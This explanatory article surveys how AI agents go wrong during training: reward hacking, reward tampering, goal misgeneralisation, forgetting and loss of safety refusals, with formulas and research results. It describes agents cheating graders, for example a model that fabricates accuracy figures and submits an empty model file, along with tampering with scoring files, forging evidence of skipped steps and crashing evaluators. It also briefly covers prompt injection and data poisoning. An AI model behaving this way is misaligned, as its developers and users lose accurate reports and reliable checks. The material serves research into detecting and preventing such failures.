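# Training-time failures of learned agents: reward hacking, catastrophic forgetting and the loss of safety behaviour

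## What can go wrong while an AI agent is being trained?

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that pursues a goal by acting. It searches the web, runs code, edits files or sends messages, checks the results, and continues until it finishes the job or something stops it. Developers produce most of this behaviour through optimisation rather than writing it by hand. A training program adjusts the model over many steps so that it scores better on some measure. If the measure is faulty or incomplete, the agent can still work, often very well, but have learned to cheat, lost abilities it used to have, or stopped refusing harmful requests. Researchers call these outcomes reward hacking, catastrophic forgetting and safety erosion. These and a few closely related failures can all happen without an attacker.

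### How an agent works

Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, define an agentic system as one that works in a loop towards a high-level goal set by a person. The system splits the goal into sub-tasks, calls tools, observes the results, revises its plan and repeats, while humans check its work much less often than it acts.

The loop is built around a language model, a network that reads text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A separate program executes some of the model's output as commands. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides an agent's actions into text, which changes nothing outside the conversation, and tool actions, which fetch information or alter the environment. The agent sees only the part of the environment that its tools return. The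 trained model is called a policy when it is viewed as a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation.

Training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine those probabilities. It requires a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly. Suppose an example answer continues with the word "invoice" and the model gives that word a probability of 0.5. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability, here 0.69. The gradient of the loss has one entry per weight, showing how a small change in that weight would raise or lower the loss. A gradient step moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. If later steps bring the probability of "invoice" up to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.11. The same weights also produce the model's answers to everything else, so changing them can cause forgetting.

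### The usual stages of training

In **pretraining**, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. This teaches it a great deal, but it continues text instead of answering questions. Verma's book on failed training runs, *What Broke & Why* (2026), notes that a model given a quiz question may well produce more quiz questions.

**Supervised fine-tuning** comes next. The model learns the form of a good response or a valid tool call by imitating example answers, with the same kind of loss as before. This stage usually goes smoothly. In one of Verma's runs, the loss fell from 1.286 to 0.307 in 313 steps, and the share of tokens the model predicted correctly rose from 75.4% to 93.3%.

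**Reinforcement learning** trains the model on its own attempts instead of on examples. A grader gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and a gradient step makes the better attempts more likely. Suppose a coding agent tries a task four times, and two attempts pass the tests and score 1 while two fail and score 0. The average is 0.5, so training raises the probability of the choices made in the passing attempts, regardless of how they passed, and lowers the probability of those made in the failing ones. If all four attempts score the same, the model learns nothing from them. Verma's search agent was stuck this way because every query it wrote was malformed. A short round of supervised fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples got it started.

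Two types of grader are common. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, called a reward model, learns to predict their preferences and supplies the scores. In reinforcement learning against automatic checks, a program supplies the scores, for instance by running tests or comparing an answer with a known solution. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes automatic checks as the dominant approach for reasoning models and agents. Flattering answers can get higher scores from a reward model but not from a program, though Verma points out that a program can still check the wrong thing.

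Classic RLHF scores one answer to one prompt. In Zhang and colleagues' formal account, by contrast, an agent takes many steps and earns a reward for completing the task, sometimes smaller rewards for progress, and otherwise zero. If a grader checks only the final state of a long session, the reward reflects little about how the agent got there.

The order of the stages varies. Verma presents RLHF before automatic checks as the standard sequence, but notes that the developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 alternated between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes three stages devoted almost entirely to automatically checked reasoning, with a short RLHF phase later. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), on an agentic model for personal devices, describes a single reinforcement learning stage that combines reward models, automatic checks and task success.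 In every version, each stage starts from the previous stage's weights and optimises its own measure.

### Measuring how far a model has moved

Developers often want to know how much a stage has changed a model's behaviour. The usual measure is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which compares two probability distributions, here those of the trained policy and the starting policy. For each possible outcome, take the logarithm of the ratio between its new and old probabilities. Then average these logarithms, weighting each outcome by its new probability:

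KL(new ‖ old) = Σ new(x) · ln( new(x) / old(x) )

Suppose an agent that is about to delete a file initially asks permission with probability 0.9 and deletes without asking with probability 0.1. The KL divergence of the new probabilities from the old is zero if training leaves them unchanged and about 0.04 if they shift to 0.8 and 0.2. If they shift to 0.5 and 0.5, it is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51, and if they swap, it is 1.76. The result depends on the direction of comparison, so the divergence of the old probabilities from the new is 0.37 for the shift to even odds.

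The number measures only distance, so the same shift would also have given 0.51 if the two outcomes had been harmless ways of wording a reply.

In what follows, KL divergence is mainly used to discourage large changes to the policy and to warn of forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) sets out a common training objective, which is the expected reward minus a constant β times the KL divergence from the starting policy. With β at 0.1, the penalty for the shift to even odds is about 0.05, so the shift improves the objective only if it raises the expected reward by more than that. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that the divergence on a new task predicts how much a model forgets.

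### Wrong signals and silent signals

These failures occur either because the training signal rewards the wrong thing or because it omits something the developers wanted the agent to keep.

The standard example of a wrong reward signal comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most players would take the aim to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the others. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, but OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect that aim. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% higher than human players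 without needing to finish the race.

The agent maximised its score, as it was trained to do, but the score was a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for the true objective. Developers use proxies because, as OpenAI observed, capturing exactly what they want is often difficult or infeasible. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) connects such cases to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper also argues that the layout of the course mattered as much as the scoring rule, because without a lagoon and reappearing targets the agent would probably not have learned to circle. A reward that seems sensible can therefore be wrong for a particular environment.

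Training can damage abilities that the reward or loss does not measure. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model, reports that RLHF on an unfiltered public set of chat prompts noticeably degraded the model's other abilities, most visibly coding. Better chat answers raised the reward, and the decline in coding did not lower it. A model can lose safety behaviour in the same way. Suppose a company takes an assistant that refuses to write malware and fine-tunes it on bookkeeping. If no training example contains a harmful request, the training loss is the same whether or not the assistant still refuses such requests.

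An agent can also learn the wrong goal when its reward is correct. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe an agent rewarded for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, in a simulated world where an expert bot was already doing so. The agent learned to follow the bot. When the researchers substituted a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too, skilfully avoiding obstacles while its reward became increasingly negative. Following the bot and finding the right order had earned the same reward during training, so the reward could not be used to distinguish them. Shah and colleagues contrast this with a failure of ability, as when they flipped the agent's view upside down and it got stuck without pursuing a wrong goal.

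### The catalogue of failures

| Failure | What it distorts or destroys | Where it arises | Training signal | What an observer of the finished agent sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | The link between a high score and a finished task | Reinforcement learning, with either type of grader | Wrong | Work that passes its checks and fails on closer inspection |
| Reward tampering | The grader or the information it receives | Reinforcement learning in which the agent's actions can affect the grader | Wrong | Excellent results, plus altered tests or scoring files if anyone looks |
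| Goal misgeneralisation | The goal, while competence survives | Any stage; it shows when circumstances change | Silent about which goal is right | Normal conduct in familiar settings, skilled pursuit of something else in new ones |
| Reward-seeking | The reason for behaving well | Mainly reinforcement learning | Silent while the grader is right, wrong when it errs | Good conduct that depends on what the model believes its grader rewards |
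| Catastrophic forgetting | Earlier abilities | Any later stage, especially supervised fine-tuning on a narrow task | Silent | Strength on the new task, weakness on older ones |
| Safety erosion | Refusals and other trained restraint | Any training that follows safety training | Silent | A capable agent that complies with requests it once refused |

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes reward tampering from gaming an intact reward function. In tampering, the agent inappropriately influences the reward process itself, either the function that computes the reward or the information fed into it. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which covers agents with tools, instead counts tampering as one category of reward hacking, and that usage is more convenient here. Its examples include editing a verifier and rewriting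 scoring scripts, which are ordinary operations for an agent that can edit files.

Reward-seeking, which is easily confused with reward hacking, describes what drives a model's choices, whether or not the model cheats. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and conditions its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. Either failure can occur without the other. The accompanying post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives the example of a model that has learned a habit of marking difficult tests to be skipped, and so hacks its reward without reasoning about a grader. A reward-seeker may behave perfectly as long as it believes good behaviour scores well.

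### Attacks and run-time errors

Agents can also fail for other reasons. In data poisoning, an attacker plants examples in the training data so that the model learns something harmful, such as a hidden response to a trigger phrase. This changes the weights, as the failures above do, but the attacker intends the result.

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, and the agent treats them as though they came from its user. The attack does not change the model's weights, so the model is the same as before once the hidden instructions are gone. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a since-patched flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that meant a specially crafted email could expose sensitive data without the user clicking anything.

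A training-time failure is in the model's weights, so every copy of the model has it. A run-time error can happen without an attacker or a faulty training signal, and it may not recur when the task is run again. Qi and colleagues warn that a minor mistake early in a long task can cascade into a serious action, and Syed and colleagues give the example of a loop that makes 10,000 unintended calls to an outside service.

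The distinction concerns causes, so a failure seen at run time may still have begun in training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) examines deployed models that exploit flaws in their instructions, for example by logging an invalid sale to reach a sales quota. It suggests that reward hacking during training may often cause this behaviour.

### Why the training curve looks healthy

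Developers monitor a training run mainly by checking that the loss falls and the reward rises, but both can happen in all six failures.

When the reward signal is wrong, the failure itself raises the reward. The circling boat was a success if judged only by points scored. In one of Verma's runs, the training score held steady at 0.50 while the share of correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) shows a similar gap on two reasoning tasks, where training accuracy rose steeply while accuracy on separate test questions stagnated or fluctuated.

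When the training signal doesn't measure a behaviour, the reward curve is accurate but incomplete. A model trained on bookkeeping really is improving at it, but the curve doesn't show whether the model can still program or still refuses to write malware. In goal misgeneralisation, too, the agent earns its reward by behaving as intended for as long as conditions stay as they were in training.

In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) distinguishes failures that developers miss because they skipped an available measurement from failures that no available signal could reveal. Forgetting is usually the first kind, since rerunning the old tests exposes it. Reward-seeking is much harder to catch, because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. More tests of the same sort therefore do not help. To tell the two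 apart, Højmark and colleagues had to fine-tune copies of a model to hold opposite beliefs about what its grader rewards, then compare their behaviour.

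## Why does optimising an imperfect reward teach an agent to cheat?

An agent learns to cheat when two conditions are met. Its proxy reward must score some bad behaviour at least as highly as good behaviour, and the agent must try that bad behaviour during training and become more likely to repeat it. A theorem from 2022 implies that almost every proxy meets the first condition. How much the agent cheats depends largely on the second, especially on how often it cheated before training compared with how often it succeeded honestly.

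### Which proxies can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J_proxy(π) be the reward that a policy π earns on average under the proxy, and J_true(π) the reward it would earn on average if the developers could score the true objective directly. The proxy is hackable if the agent could switch from some policy π to another policy π′ with

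J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

Under this definition, some change of policy would raise the proxy reward and lower the true one. Whether it is met depends on the environment and on which policies the agent could adopt. Training need not ever make that change.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. This proxy is unhackable because the robot can only increase its reward by cleaning more of the attic and bedroom. Each extra room makes up for leaving the kitchen dirty, so the owner never ends up with fewer clean rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because the robot gets more reward for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, which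 the owner would prefer.

Even the first proxy becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic one day in ten and otherwise does nothing earns more proxy reward on average than one that cleans only the kitchen every day (0.1 against 0), but it is worth much less to the owner (0.1 against 1).

The main theorem generalises this. When the agent's possible policies include a policy and every small adjustment to its action probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the possible policies exactly as the true objective does, or if either the proxy or the true objective gives every policy the same reward, so no useful simplification of the true objective is safe in this strict sense.

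An agent can increase an imperfect reward while reducing the intended one because expected reward is a sum of how often the policy takes each action in each situation, weighted by the reward for doing so. Each reward therefore behaves like a uniform slope on a map of policies. If the imperfect reward rises to the north and the intended reward rises to the north-east, a walker who heads mostly west and slightly north climbs the first slope and descends the second. Such a direction always exists unless both slopes rise the same way, and an agent that can make any small adjustment to its policy can move in it.

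The theorem assumes finitely many situations and actions, and a reward that doesn't depend on earlier history. It still holds for only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, but not when the agent is limited to a finite list of policies. In that finite case, a second theorem guarantees that every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition for this second theorem, requiring that the policies' action frequencies do not all lie on one straight line. Language models are closer to the case covered by the first theorem, since training can adjust their probabilities continuously, although a network with a limited number of weights cannot make every adjustment that theorem assumes.

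Skalse and colleagues' theorem establishes that flaws exist, but they concede that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". They also call their definition arguably too strict, because it counts policy changes that training is unlikely to make. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, though that would be an excellent outcome with a poor dishwashing score.

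### How training amplifies a flaw

For one task with a set of possible outcomes x, each with reward r(x), the usual training objective with a KL penalty of strength β is

Σ new(x) · r(x) − β · Σ new(x) · ln( new(x) / old(x) )

At the best policy, moving a little probability from one outcome to another brings no gain. This means that r(x) − β · ln( new(x) / old(x) ) must have the same value for every outcome. Rearranging gives the solution:

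new(x) = old(x) · exp( r(x) / β ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies each outcome's starting probability by a factor that depends only on its reward. If an honest solution and a cheat earn the same reward, both grow by the same factor, and the ratio between them stays exactly as it was.

In an invented example with β = 0.2, honest success and the cheat both score 1, and failure scores 0. The factor is exp(1/0.2), or about 148, for both honest success and the cheat, and 1 for failure.

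| Task | Honest success | Cheat | Failure | Measured pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, before training | 20% | 1% | 79% | 21% |
| Easy, after training | 92.9% | 4.6% | 2.5% | 97.5% |
| Hard, before training | 0.1% | 1% | 98.9% | 1.1% |
| Hard, after training | 5.7% | 56.6% | 37.7% | 62.3% |

The grader and the training method are the same for both tasks. On the easy task, the agent starts out 20 times as likely to succeed honestly as to cheat, and this ratio holds after training, with honest success at about 93% and cheating at about 5%. On the hard task, it starts out ten times as likely to cheat as to succeed honestly, so training brings cheating to about 57% and honest success to only about 6%. A developer watching the pass rate on the hard task sees it climb from 1.1% to 62%, but ten of every eleven passes are cheats.

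Changing β does not alter the ratio of cheating to honest success. With β at 0.1, the agent cheats on the hard task about 91% of the time and succeeds honestly about 9% of the time. With β at 1, it cheats only 2.7% of the time but hardly ever succeeds honestly. The ratio does change if the two kinds of solution earn different rewards. For example, if honest solutions averaged a reward of 0.8 because they sometimes failed a test, training with β at 0.2 would increase the odds of cheating over honest success by a further factor of 2.7.

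The formula describes the ideal end point, but real training can do worse because it reinforces only the attempts it samples. In 64 attempts at the hard task, the chance of at least one cheat is about 47%, while the chance of at least one honest success is about 6%. Early updates will therefore often reinforce only the cheat.

Whether the hard task is a case of hacking depends on the definition. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict one, from Laidlaw and colleagues. It considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, such as the starting policy, and counts a proxy as hackable only if optimising it leaves the true reward below that policy's level. If a cheat is no worse than a failure, the hard task does not qualify, because honest success rose from 0.1% to nearly 6%. But cheats are often worse than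 failures, because a failed test at least alerts someone. If each cheat does the developers more than a tenth as much harm as an honest success does them good, the trained agent is worth less to them than the untrained one.

### Over-optimisation curves

In the example, the cheat was available from the start and the reward for it never changed. A reward model has many small errors, and their effect grows as the policy produces outputs less like those the reward model was trained on. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using models of the GPT-3 generation.

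Human judgements would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They treated its score, which they called the gold reward, as the true reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, and then optimised a policy against each proxy while tracking the gold reward.

They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, leaves the model's weights alone: the model writes n answers, and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The KL divergence between the chosen answers and ordinary ones is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and the starting policy's gold reward set to zero, the results fitted two curves:

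- **Best-of-n:** R(d) = d (α − β d)
- **Reinforcement learning:** R(d) = d (α − β ln d)

Here α and β are constants fitted separately for each method, and this β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.

Both curves rise and then fall, peaking where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the gold reward peaks at α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for instance, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing among about 150 answers, and choosing among more lowers the gold reward. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β ln d − β, so the gold reward peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

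Two kinds of error shape the curves, and the milder is random noise. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, picking the highest score partly selects for high noise. When the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point of proxy reward brings only half a point of true reward on average. The noise slows progress but never reverses it, so it cannot explain the fall.

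Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. Suppose longer answers were always better in its training data. The reward model would learn to favour length, and optimisation would then produce answers so long that the extra length no longer improved them. The β term captures this error, which grows with optimisation, and β was steadily smaller for larger proxy reward models.

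One test question was the riddle of what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of ten answers, a small proxy rated "A sponge" highest, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it rated a sentence about tornadoes highest, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Scores on single questions are erratic, and the gold score on this one later recovered. The smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

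Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model to exploit. Gao and colleagues warned, though, that their models were too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately, and that the curves might not hold for models that could.

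### Rare but enormous errors

A KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, where a reward model is usually most reliable. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this protection can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

Suppose typical answers score around 0, but one answer in a million triggers a fault in the reward model and scores 10,000. A policy that gives this answer one time in a thousand raises its average reward by about 10. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is only 0.006, so with a penalty coefficient β of 0.2, the penalty is about 0.001. The other 999 answers are no better or worse than before. If scores instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, no policy at the same KL divergence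 could raise the average by more than about 0.11.

Kwa and colleagues showed that when errors are heavy-tailed, there are always policies with arbitrarily high proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence but almost no gain in true reward. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of an answer's true quality, and quality itself is light-tailed with no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty makes the true reward grow without limit.

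They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, using random text, ordinary model output and a search for inputs with unusually high scores. Most of the evidence pointed to light tails. The best input the search found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the reward by only 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs, so worse ones may exist. The catastrophic case is possible in theory, but they did not observe it.

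However, Gao and colleagues saw the true reward fall in practice. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this happens because the assumption of independence fails. In their example, the proxy is right on average for answers of every quality, but it is accurate for very good and very bad answers and noisy for mediocre ones. Selecting for extremely high scores then selects mediocre answers that the proxy happens to overrate.

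A pass-or-fail test cannot have heavy-tailed errors, because its score never exceeds 1. This rules out the catastrophe, but an agent can still cheat, as happened in the hard task above, where every score was 0 or 1.

### The proxy compression hypothesis

In their April 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues propose that three forces together explain all such cases. They call this the proxy compression hypothesis.

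The first force is objective compression. What people want from an answer depends on many features, such as truth, tone and safety, and a grader reduces them to one score. Very different behaviours can then earn the same score, such as a valid proof and a fabricated argument that reach the same final answer. The second force is optimisation amplification, in which training pushes the policy towards whichever high-scoring behaviour is easiest to reach. The third is co-adaptation, in which developers repair the grader and the policy adapts to the repaired version. The grader and the policy can then end up sharing blind spots instead of losing them.

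Much of this gives new names to what was already known. In the hard task, "compression" refers to the honest solution and the cheat both scoring 1, and "amplification" refers to the factor of 148. Almost any past case fits, because any grader that checks less than the whole objective counts as compressed. Wang and colleagues go further and call hacking "the inevitable consequence of optimization under information bottlenecks". *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) disputes this, pointing out that a single number can perfectly preserve the ranking a task requires. Hacking arises when the score omits something or measures it wrongly and the optimiser can exploit the error.

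The hypothesis can be tested. Wang and colleagues use it to explain why hacking gets worse as models get smarter. If compression is the cause, graders that check more of the objective should also reduce hacking. Gao and colleagues had already found evidence against the first claim. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward.

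There is less evidence on co-adaptation. Under simplifying assumptions, the curve for reinforcement learning implies that splitting the same distance into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds βd ln k to the true reward. Repeated repair would then help, but with diminishing returns, and Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which the gains did diminish. Two experiments from 2026 test the other parts of the hypothesis more directly, but both kept the grader fixed, so neither tests co-adaptation.

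### Agents in grid worlds

The AI Safety Gridworlds (2017) are small grid games. Some of them have both an observed reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden reward, which reflects what the designers wanted. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned these games into text and trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on the observed reward. The prompt included the grid, the agent's symbol and its four possible moves, but not the goal.

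Two of the games had a flawed reward. In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut crosses a forbidden tile, and the observed reward includes the penalty for crossing that tile only when a supervisor is present. In Boat Race, a simplified version of the CoastRunners problem, the agent earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, and it can collect them by stepping back and forth over one tile instead of completing laps.

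| Game and model size | Observed reward before | Hidden reward before | Observed reward after | Hidden reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor, 7 billion | −50 | −56 | about 25 | about 10 |
| Absent Supervisor, 14 billion | −63 | −63 | about 40 | about 25 |
| Boat Race, 7 billion | −24 | −23 | about 22 | near 0 |
| Boat Race, 14 billion | −35 | −29 | about 22 | near 0 |

The two scores were close before training and clearly different afterwards. The 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models showed the same pattern. The results for the larger models are less certain than they appear in the table, because one of the three 7-billion-parameter runs of Absent Supervisor stalled and the 14-billion-parameter runs of both games stopped early for lack of computing budget.

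The hidden reward also rose in every row, so training did improve these agents by the designers' own measure, but by less than the observed reward implied. This would not count as hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

Boat Race closely resembles the hard task in the invented example. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps without training on the game. It earned a hidden reward of 48 but an observed reward of only 24, barely more than the 22 that the smaller, trained models got by stepping back and forth. The observed reward was therefore almost the same for both behaviours. The trained models found the back-and-forth trick immediately and, according to Çağatan and Zhao, never sampled a policy that completed laps.

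Çağatan and Zhao explain this as a failure of exploration caused by competence. A model that can already read the grid heads straight for the nearest reward, and training reinforces that before anything better turns up. They tried several remedies:

- Assigning credit to individual steps instead of whole games made no difference.
- Prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed the outcome.
- Showing the agent its last ten moves instead of two did not help.
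- A small bonus for randomness had no effect on the flawed games, and a larger one reduced the output to nonsense.

The agents may not have known what the designers wanted, since the prompt withheld the goal. Çağatan and Zhao checked this with Qwen3-235B-Instruct, which they had not trained on the games. Telling it to complete laps raised its hidden reward from −9 to 22. They stress that this is still well below 48, but it closes more than half of the gap, so ambiguity explains a good deal of it. The test does not show what would happen if the agent knew the goal during training.

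Two other games, where the observed reward was the true one, served as a comparison. In one, training worked well at every size. In the other, most models learned to end the game early by walking into the water, because each extra step lost them a point and they had not found the real exit. Poor exploration can therefore ruin training even when the reward is correct.

The gap was about the same at 14 billion parameters as at 7 billion, so the results give little support to the idea that reward hacking grows with capability, at least in this range.

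### Answers graded against a rubric

A rubric is a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria for a good answer to a particular question. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is their share of the total weight. Developers use rubrics for questions whose answers no program can mark. A rubric should lose less information than a single overall rating because it spells out many aspects of quality.

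In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, once with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A separate panel of three models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then marked the same answers against the same rubrics. At each checkpoint, Mahmoud and colleagues identified the criteria for which the grader had newly given credit and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected.

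| Grader and subject | Share of new credits that were wrong |
|---|---|
| Weak, medicine | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak, science | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong, medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Strong, science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The share could have risen partly because the model had already met the criteria that were easy to meet honestly, but the strong grader's flat results suggest this is not the whole explanation. Performance on HealthBench, an outside medical test, also declined under the weak grader. The score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, much like the curves of Gao and colleagues. Under the strong grader, it was still rising at the end.

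Both graders made the same kinds of mistake, but the weak one made about seven times as many. It gave credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or were merely on the right topic. Both graders used the same rubrics, so the difference came from how accurately they applied them, not from gaps in the rubrics. Repeating the weak-grader medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters produced nearly the same rise in wrong credits, again with no sign that larger models hack more.

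But the strong grader did not solve the problem. Using the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained model's medical answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions. When the same three models judged overall quality without the rubrics, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points after training, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

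The likely reason is how the rubrics were weighted. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and less than 9% depended on whether the answer was correct or left something out. The model learned to write longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. This is the best support for the compression hypothesis in either experiment, because quality fell on exactly the points that the rubrics barely scored. The evidence is still correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge, because they did not retrain the model with reweighted rubrics. They also ran each configuration only once.

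Their panel members are language models too, and may share the graders' blind spots. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on grader errors, describes an experiment in which policies trained against judges that reason before scoring also fooled the stronger judge used as the reference.

A policy also has to be able to find a grader's flaw before it can exploit it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed for planting known biases in a judge and observing whether policies learn to exploit them. *Checking the Checkers* summarises an experiment of this kind in which policies began to exploit most of the biases after 68 to 478 training steps. Biases less closely tied to the task took longer to exploit, and two of the eight were not exploited during the experiment. These results are what one would expect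 if training can only amplify behaviour that the policy already produces occasionally, and they are hard to reconcile with the claim that hacking is inevitable.

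## What forms does reward hacking take, and how often do current agents do it?

Training can amplify only the cheats that an agent tries, but an agent with a command line and file access can try many. For the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (May 2026), independent researcher Kunvar Thaman sorted these cheats into six categories and measured how often 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek used them. The rates ranged from 0% to 13.9%. Rates in other 2026 tests were anywhere from under 1% to over 60%, partly because models differ and partly because researchers measure different things.

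### Six kinds of cheating

Each model had 15 minutes per task and worked in a sandbox, an isolated computer with no internet access. The tasks resembled ordinary technical work, such as training a model on raw data, tracing a fault through log files, speeding up a program or rebuilding records from scattered files. The instructions described the job and did not mention cheating or monitoring.

A grader outside the sandbox recomputed the right answers on hidden data. Separately, a set of fixed rules searched the record of every command and file access for signs of cheating. A run could therefore count as both correct and cheating. The rules covered six categories:

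- **Leakage:** The agent takes the answer from information that happens to lie near the task, such as a file of precomputed results next to the input data. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term "solution contamination" for something very similar. Its example is a coding agent that looks through a project's version history and finds out how someone later fixed the bug.
- **Tampering:** This is reward tampering, for instance by writing to scoring files that are meant to be read-only.
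- **Sequence manipulation:** The agent skips required steps and forges the evidence that it did them.
- **Proxy gaming:** The agent exploits a weak check or a stand-in measure. It might submit a file that has the right format and almost no content.
- **Special-casing:** The agent fits its solution to the tests it can see, for instance by writing the expected answers directly into the program, which then fails on anything else.
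- **Denial of evaluation:** The agent tries to avoid a bad score by crashing the grader or making it run out of time or memory. These attempts earned no credit, but Thaman still counted them as cheating.

Sequence manipulation was the most common, at 31% of cheating episodes, followed by leakage at 24%.

In one case of sequence manipulation, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to build a machine-learning model in five steps, from preparing the data to evaluating the result. It read the code of the program that would check its submission. That program checked that the final report contained three numbers measuring the model's accuracy and that a model file existed, but never opened the file. The agent made up three plausible numbers, wrote them into the report and saved an empty model file. Its reasoning described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints". The submission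 passed every automatic check, and only the recomputation on hidden data exposed it.

Among models whose reasoning is visible, 72% of cheating episodes included an explicit rationale, which typically presented the shortcut as a sensible way to save effort. Thaman takes this as a sign that many models treat cheating as legitimate problem-solving. However, the written reasoning may not reflect why the model cheated, and checking only the reasoning would miss the other 28% of episodes.

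### Rates on the Reward Hacking Benchmark

Each model attempted 40 independent task instances, ten from each of four families, and 35 chains of up to seven linked tasks. The cheating rates are shares of all the separately scored steps and chains, so they can be smaller than one in 40. These are the results for nine of the 13 models:

| Model | Tasks solved | Cheating on standard tasks | Cheating on harder variants |
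|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
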